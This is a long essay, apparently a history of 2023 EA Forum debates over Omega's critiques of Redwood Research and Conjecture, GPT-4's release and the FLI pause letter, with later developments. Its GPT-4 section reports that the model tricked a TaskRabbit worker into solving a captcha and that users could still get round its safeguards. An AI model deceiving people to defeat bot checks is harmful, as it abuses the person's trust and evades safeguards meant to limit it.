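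Nanda doubted that the money would have gone to other researchers if Redwood hadn't existed, because Open Philanthropy was short of staff time to assess grants. Steinhardt replied that Redwood had used up some of that time too. He was also disappointed that Open Philanthropy had not funded several academics whom he considered obvious choices. One of its grantmakers explained that Steinhardt had sent a list of names in November and December, when the grantmaker was busy with applications from people who had lost FTX money. The grantmaker regretted not contacting some of the people on the list by February. The exchange supports Omega's claim that good researchers elsewhere could have used more funding, though the fault was Open Philanthropy's rather than Redwood's.

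Omega mistakenly wrote that no other non-profit lab had received as much from Open Philanthropy as Redwood. FayLadybug pointed out that OpenAI was still a non-profit when it received a $30 million grant in 2017. The author who replied for Omega hadn't known that OpenAI had been a non-profit. Omega corrected the post but still thought OpenAI was a poor comparison, because it had since created a for-profit company and attracted large investors.

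Thomas's reply is better evidence of waste than the comparison with CHAI. He wrote that Redwood's output was too low and that its biggest mistake had been growing too quickly, before it knew exactly what kind of research it wanted to produce. He called this "an unforced error on our part", and Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about it several times.

### Ties to the funder

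Karnofsky was in an unusual position to give that warning because he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, and Redwood had told Forum users in October 2021 that he, Thomas and Christiano made up its board. According to Omega, two members of Redwood's leadership were or had been in relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and a board member was married to another. Many Open Philanthropy staff also worked at Constellation, and the funder paid Redwood for the space.

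FayLadybug defended the board seat as normal and responsible, and noted that critics had blamed FTX's investors for not having one. A director appointed by a funder can watch how the lab spends its grants, but someone who helps run a lab is not an independent judge of whether it deserves another grant. Karnofsky's warnings also didn't stop Redwood from expanding.

The personal relationships are harder to assess. One reader asked who was involved, whether the relationships overlapped with the grants, and whether the grantmakers could have influenced the decisions. Omega had named nobody and given no dates. Thomas's reply did not dispute the ties, and none of Omega's logged edits withdrew the claim. The ties show that Open Philanthropy needed a strict rule about who could work on Redwood's grants, but they do not show that it lacked one or that anyone broke it.

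Another user asked that month what had happened to the OpenAI board seat that Open Philanthropy obtained with its 2017 grant. Karnofsky had also held that seat, until 2021.

### Staff and visitors

Omega had heard of several people whom Redwood dismissed, sometimes with little warning, after a personal crisis or a conflict at work made them temporarily less productive. It also described frequent burnout and work trials that lasted several months, in one case four. At least four people had left, thought of leaving or turned down work because of the culture and the shortage of women. Omega wrote that Redwood's leaders did not treat culture or diversity as a priority, and added that Redwood had privately disagreed.

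Two commenters described bad experiences at Redwood. One said an "awful" time there had left them with work-related trauma, and that it was some comfort to learn others had been through the same. The account was anonymous, so a moderator attached the new standard warning about uncorroborated claims. The other had learned from an automated email that Redwood had ended their short contract early, and several staff hadn't replied to questions about it. After talking to Shlegeris, this commenter attributed what happened to a communication problem.

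Thomas wrote that he felt bad about people's unexpectedly bad experiences and attributed them partly to the rapid growth. A reader asked whether Redwood had ever dismissed someone for a drop in productivity after a personal crisis, and whether it normally gave warnings first. Thomas had not addressed either point in his statement. Omega had heard that Redwood was changing who managed the research team and would start giving people two months' notice or feedback.

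Omega revised its claims about Constellation more than any others after publication. On the first morning it removed a complaint about unwelcome flirting because the person who reported it said it had happened elsewhere. It also specified which of the remaining incidents had happened in the office. Omega had originally written that more than ten people, five of them members, felt pressure to defer to others or act in a certain way. The commenter Larks found this so broad as to be "effectively meaningless", since every workplace expects some deference. On 4 April Omega added that people felt they had to agree with funders and senior figures, for instance over lunch. It also mistakenly put a sentence thanking Larks for the criticism in the post itself.

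The woman from ARC Evals said she felt very comfortable at Constellation and had never felt that people there valued her for her dating potential. Five to ten of Omega's contacts had said they did feel that way. She acknowledged that she was sometimes oblivious to things that bothered others. Bill Zito, who helped run the office, invited people to email him, and Nanda suggested that an anonymous form would bring in more criticism. Her account and those of Omega's contacts may both be accurate, because women can experience the same office differently. Nobody had surveyed the members, so these accounts can't establish how common the problems were.

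### Anonymous critics and advance drafts

Sarah Levin had argued earlier in the month that readers can judge an anonymous argument on its merits but not an anonymous report about a workplace. Omega's critique contained both. Commenters could check and correct its claims about grants within days, but they had to take its account of the dismissals largely on trust. Omega's authors did spend at least 50 hours on the post and at least ten more answering comments, and they kept a public log of their edits, so Omega was not the kind of throwaway account that Levin most distrusted.

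After Omega's second critique, another anonymous user called on the authors to disclose their funding, employers and conflicts of interest. The user suggested that a small panel of trusted people could check these details privately, so that critics could stay anonymous to everyone else. A commenter said that if people now felt they needed an anonymous account even to criticise Omega, its authors probably had good reason to hide their names. The panel is a sensible idea, but in a field this small, members with no ties to the critics, the labs or Open Philanthropy would be hard to find.

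In "Run Posts By Orgs", published in late March, Jeff Kaufman asked critics to show organisations a draft before publishing, because staff otherwise have to rush out a reply, perhaps in their free time, or answer after most readers have moved on. Omega had shared a draft with Redwood, and Thomas was able to draw on notes he had made over several months. But one commenter was surprised that Redwood, despite the notice, hadn't responded to the points about senior staff, communication with other researchers or conflicts of interest. Sharing a draft takes the critic's time and may help an employer guess who talked to the critic. It also doesn't replace independent review. Omega said a few reviewers from outside Redwood would have caught errors such as the one Sempere found, and promised to use some next time.

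Organizations could also share drafts with their critics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shown Soares a draft of the company's plan for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Soares published his comments in March. He thought Altman had softened some wording but hadn't engaged with their main disagreements.

### Conjecture and Redwood's later account

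Omega's second critique, published in June 2023, was much harsher. It was about Conjecture, a London company that had raised about $10 million, mainly from venture capitalists, to work on alignment. Omega called Conjecture's research low-quality, advised people to work at most other safety organisations instead, and accused its chief executive, Connor Leahy, of misrepresenting the company to funders and officials. Omega gave few details of the last accusation because its sources wanted confidentiality. Conjecture called the post "a hit piece" and said most of it came from confidential discussions with FTX's grantmakers in 2022. Omega replied that over 90 per cent came from public information and its authors' own impressions, but removed two details.

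Commenters again objected that ambitious research may fail many times before it succeeds. In July Omega answered that $10 million would pay for 33 years of one person's work at $300,000 a year, enough to try several approaches, and that good researchers usually fail in ways that teach others something. This answers Steinhardt better than Omega's March reply did, though Omega didn't say how long a funder should wait. Omega had also promised critiques of Constellation and Anthropic, but a later reader was sorry that the series had stopped.

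Shlegeris has since become Redwood's chief executive, and the lab now works mainly on ways to limit the harm an AI system could do even if its developers have failed to align it. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, 2026), he was glad to put some of the organisation's history on the public record. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, a machine-written encyclopedia entry, quotes him as saying the injury project "went kind of surprisingly badly". He and Omega agree that the project failed, but Omega had thought the failure entirely predictable.

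## Test results and public argument: GPT-4 and the pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the day before TIME's story about Bankman-Fried, and published a long set of exam results with it. The company's announcement, *GPT-4*, used a simulated bar exam as its main example. GPT-4 scored in around the top 10 per cent of test takers, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in around the bottom 10 per cent.

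The full results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) were more uneven. GPT-4 scored 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English exams, which American pupils take for university credit, the same as GPT-3.5. GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. It scored 30 out of 150 on one school mathematics competition, six points below GPT-3.5. A minority of the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI also marked each exam without them and reported the lower score. The company withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

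OpenAI also published a system card, a document describing a model's risks and what the developer has done about them. It covered risks including bias, disinformation, over-reliance, privacy, cybersecurity and the spread of weapons. More than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave. GPT-4 answered requests for forbidden content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5, though OpenAI admitted that users could still get round its safeguards. In one test, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

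The Forum's thread on GPT-4's release had only 18 comments. One reader wondered why the English scores had stalled. Another suggested asking whether you can drive from Boston to Portland, Maine, without passing through New Hampshire, a question ChatGPT usually got wrong. You can, by going through Canada. When one user tried the question once, GPT-4 correctly answered yes but gave a route through New Hampshire.

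Users also learned that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had become notorious in February for insulting people, ran on GPT-4. One asked how the chatbot's behavior fitted with OpenAI's statement that the model was better at staying within its limits. Another guessed that Microsoft was using a version without the final round of training on human ratings.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made the longest objection. An American academic needs approval from an ethics board to study the behaviour of even ten people, but OpenAI was collecting detailed personal data from over 100 million users without such a review. Miller thought an honest consent form would warn users that their data might help build systems that could take their jobs or endanger the species. He also suggested that OpenAI might be breaking federal rules if it had taken federal research money, but he didn't know whether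 it had. His ethical complaint doesn't depend on the funding, and the system card didn't address it.

### What the letter asked for

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, had planned to publicise it later, but someone broke the embargo. Stein-Perlman (2023) shared it with Forum users on 29 March in *FLI open letter*.

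The institute asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders and joined by every key developer. If the labs didn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors, to make advanced systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not ask anyone to withdraw existing products or stop AI research in general.

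"More powerful than GPT-4" was hard to define. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on the computation used in a training run. But OpenAI had just refused to say how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so nobody could have set or checked that limit without the company's help.

Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures in the first days. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) put the total above 30,000 by the letter's first anniversary. The institute's page now shows 31,810. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives a higher figure of over 33,700, so the institute may have removed some names.

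### Arguments over signing

Chris Leong thought people should support the letter because it would widen the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme. Leong accepted that the timing might be wrong, but doubted that anyone could get the same people to sign, or the press to pay attention, a second time. Other users worried about "crying wolf", since the public might ignore a later, better-founded warning if nothing terrible happened for a few years. MaxRa expected political interest in AI to grow anyway and was wary of risking the movement's reputation on something that might not be well thought through.

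Another user asked why AI safety experts didn't have a better letter ready, since they had long expected such an opportunity. MaxRa guessed that the experts had put little effort into public campaigning and that some topics in AI policy depended on one or two extremely busy people.

Leong was right about the attention. The New York Times, the BBC and most large American broadcasters covered the letter within days, and the public seems to have kept paying attention since. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans now think AI development is moving too fast. That figure can't be attributed to the letter, because much has happened in AI since 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with the fear that an early warning would make people complacent.

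Miller wrote the highest-scoring comment in the thread. He argued that the United States, with 4 per cent of the world's people, was imposing the risk on everyone else and using China as an excuse. Americans had justified the atomic bomb by pointing to Germany and the hydrogen bomb by pointing to the Soviet Union, and he thought they had exaggerated both threats. His argument is stronger for the atomic bomb than for the hydrogen bomb, because the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device less than a year after the Americans. Miller also claimed that American companies had a legal duty to put quarterly profits first, but withdrew the claim after MaxRa corrected him. Jason added that shareholders would soon replace a board that gave up large profits, so the result might be much the same.

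A user called JWS doubted that China would race ahead if America slowed down, because a Chinese government that wanted to dominate the century would have no use for an AI it couldn't control. A commenter on LessWrong, a related forum, worried that a pause would let rivals catch up with OpenAI, leaving several companies so evenly matched that none could risk being cautious. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but six months was only the minimum, and the reply didn't cover the longer pause that the letter allowed.

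Several readers wondered why the proposed pause was six months long. A user called aqwalnut complained that the institute never explained the figure, or what GPT-4 could do that made a halt urgent. Peter McCluskey took it as a guess at how long the leading companies might be willing to comply. An academic who signed had told Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on alignment at OpenAI, that GPT-4 had made researchers' papers on ChatGPT's safety problems obsolete, and that six months would give them time to publish the next batch. Greg Colbourn, the letter's keenest supporter in the thread, thought that any half-decent first step was worth taking while people were still shocked by GPT-4, and that even a much better letter two months later would be worth less.

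The institute conceded that its proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped the pause would create the political will for them. This makes sense as a campaign strategy but fits badly with the demand for safety beyond reasonable doubt. One LessWrong user refused to sign for this reason. If companies later announced that they had met the standard, a signatory who had never believed it was achievable would look dishonest.

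### Signatures and Elon Musk

Supporters considered the variety of signatories very important. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most respected AI researchers, as well as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio wrote in April that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that AI had advanced faster than he expected.

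The institute hadn't checked the names before publishing them, and pranksters added false ones. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was briefly listed and had to deny signing. The institute then began verifying signatures and said that the prominent names at the top were genuine. The mistake gave critics something easy to attack in the days when most people heard of the letter.

Elon Musk was the more lasting problem. Will Aldred, who had signed, quoted a Forbes article saying that Musk had tried to take over OpenAI in 2018, left when its leaders refused, and broken a promise to donate. The article also said the Musk Foundation was the institute's main funder. Aldred thought this history was perhaps 20 per cent of the reason the letter existed. In April he added a report that Musk had registered a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March and had secured thousands of processors for it.

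Musk therefore stood to gain if OpenAI stopped. The institute said that its staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and that the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. Musk's interests are a good reason to discount his own signature, but hardly Bengio's. Tristan Williams leaned towards signing but wondered whether a movement that had just suffered from its ties to Bankman-Fried should associate itself with another billionaire.

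### Yudkowsky's demand for a shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign for the opposite reason: he thought the Future of Life Institute was asking for too little. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. He expected everyone on Earth to die if companies carried on.

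He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and limit the computation used in training, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. He said they should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement, and to accept some risk of nuclear war.

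jacquesthibs (2023) posted the article to the Forum that night under its original title, and feared that it would cost AI safety people their credibility. David Mathers thought that someone whose estimate of doom was far above most experts' should be very cautious about extreme measures, though he granted that advising governments was less dangerous than acting alone, since governments would hear from other experts too. Daniel Eth compared the plan to the treaty banning biological weapons. He expected that a country defying a ban backed by the major powers would face diplomacy and sanctions long before bombs. JWS mentioned Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. Jason pointed out that neither target had nuclear weapons, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia.

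A user called justsaying put the risk from AI below 20 per cent and called bombing Chinese data centres "absolutely insane". Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered that even a 15 per cent risk of extinction would be far more frightening than nuclear war. Whether such a policy makes sense depends on how much it would change the risks of extinction and nuclear war, which neither figure shows. A policy that cut the risk of extinction from 15 per cent to 10 per cent would save lives on balance only if it added less than about five percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. That limit would be somewhat higher if many people would survive the war. The user justsaying asked Bensinger for estimates of both changes and got no reply.

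Devin Kalish, who was fairly sympathetic to the plan, pointed out that Yudkowsky condemned private violence against AI companies and relied on the authority of states, but never said how many countries would have to sign before they had a right to threaten the rest.

Lilly, a Forum user, sent the article to four friends with no connection to EA or AI to see how outsiders would react. All four wanted slower development or more safeguards, although two found the writing overdone. This is a tiny sample, but most of the others arguing about public reaction had only Twitter as evidence.

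### Who would use the time

A pause helps only if people use it to make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) argued on the same day, in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, that very few people could. He accepted an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers and compared it with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, a ratio of roughly one to 300. By his count, about seven of OpenAI's 400 people worked on scalable alignment, the problem of controlling systems more capable than their supervisors.

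These figures are rough. The 100,000 was a guess based on the 30,000 people who attended one conference in 2021. Aschenbrenner counted 20 to 30 safety researchers among Anthropic's staff of just over 100, a far better ratio than OpenAI's, but he included interpretability researchers at Anthropic and excluded them at OpenAI. Some research also improves both safety and performance, as a commenter noted, so any count depends on what qualifies as safety research.

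Aschenbrenner's technical argument was more careful. Companies made chatbots behave by having people rate their answers and training the models to give the kind of answers people preferred. If a future model proposed a business plan with thousands of lines of code, and no human could tell whether the plan broke the law, no human could rate it properly. The training would then fail when the stakes were highest. He nevertheless put the risk of an AI catastrophe within 20 years at only about 5 per cent. He thought alignment was a solvable engineering problem and wanted billion-dollar projects staffed by the best machine-learning researchers.

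Aschenbrenner's post scored 330 points, more than either the letter or Yudkowsky's article. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected when Forum staff later featured it, saying it caricatured other people's work and aimed to persuade rather than explain. Miller rejected the post's main premise. People, companies and countries have conflicting values, so he saw no reason to think anyone could align an AI with humanity as a whole, and he feared that the hope of a solution encouraged companies to keep going. A user called yefreitor replied that a superintelligence that followed almost any normal person's wishes would still be acceptable. Miller's argument is about whose values an AI should serve, while Aschenbrenner was asking whether an AI would reliably obey anyone.

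### What the public thought

In early April the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about the letter. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine per cent supported a pause and 13 per cent opposed it. In the same poll, 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

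Forum users objected that the question gave only one side, and YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people with three versions of the question. Later in April, Rethink Priorities used a version that mentioned technology leaders on both sides.

| Poll | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | The signatories' case | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | Nothing | 57% | 22% |
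| YouGov, second poll | The signatories' case | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | The signatories' case and the critics' | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | Leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |

About 330 people answered each version in YouGov's second poll, so the differences between 57, 60 and 61 per cent could easily be due to chance. The drop from 69 to 61 per cent is larger, and the wording was the same. The first poll had asked beforehand whether AI would overtake human intelligence, which may have made people more nervous. The letter had also been in the news more recently when the first poll was taken.

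Most people had probably never thought about the subject, and one Forum user warned that such answers neither last nor affect how people vote. Other results support this warning. A quarter of YouGov's respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity, and Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 per cent of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Still, support for a pause exceeded opposition by at least two to one in every version, so the polls are decent evidence for Leong's view that politicians could discuss a pause without seeming extreme.

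### Could GPT-5 build GPT-6?

One disagreement under the letter was specific enough to check. Colbourn wrote that OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to speed up work on GPT-5. He feared that if GPT-5 could then make GPT-6 on its own, the process might get out of control and produce an unstoppable superintelligence. The user titotal put the chance of GPT-5 making GPT-6 on its own at "approximately 0%".

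Colbourn and titotal both relied on a sentence in OpenAI's announcement about the company's use of GPT-4 for support, sales, content moderation and programming. Having programmed with GPT, titotal thought it replaced the tedious search for code examples but made plenty of errors and left the design work to people. Colbourn answered that this still freed engineers' time, but titotal thought it didn't free much, since other steps, such as collecting human ratings, would go no faster. It was unclear to titotal whether GPT-6 or GPT-7 could design a successor. It might be possible if the job only meant adding computing power and automating the data collection, but titotal didn't expect the next few models to find better algorithms.

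OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and GPT-5 did not build it unaided, so titotal was right on the literal question. But we can't tell from one outcome whether the chance was 0 or 10 per cent.

Colbourn was closer to right about how much AI would help. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code, so it is more than a substitute for looking things up. METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reported that this length rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for the best model in early 2026, a 180-fold increase.

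Open-ended research has proved harder. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies from 2026, each based on the central question of an unpublished paper. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected their findings. Two cases are thin evidence, but they fit the division titotal expected between routine work and new ideas. Much more of the work now counts as routine, however.

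The question is still open. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating AI research as not reached, and FutureSearch estimates about a 30 per cent chance that a crossing will be reported by the end of 2027.

### Pauses since 2023

AI development did not stop in 2023. That September, the Forum held *AI Pause Debate Week*, whose organiser invited people to debate whether campaigning for a pause was worthwhile. The organiser thought the letter was unlikely to halt development but had drawn substantial attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce extinction risk.

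In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further than the pause letter with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter. Like Yudkowsky's proposal, the ban would have no end date, but the statement does not mention airstrikes.

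On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that it had delayed the large training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, but it has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

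This is much less than the institute wanted in 2023, when it asked every lab to stop for at least six months under outside verification. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their estimate doesn't cover how much safer Anthropic can make the model in six weeks.
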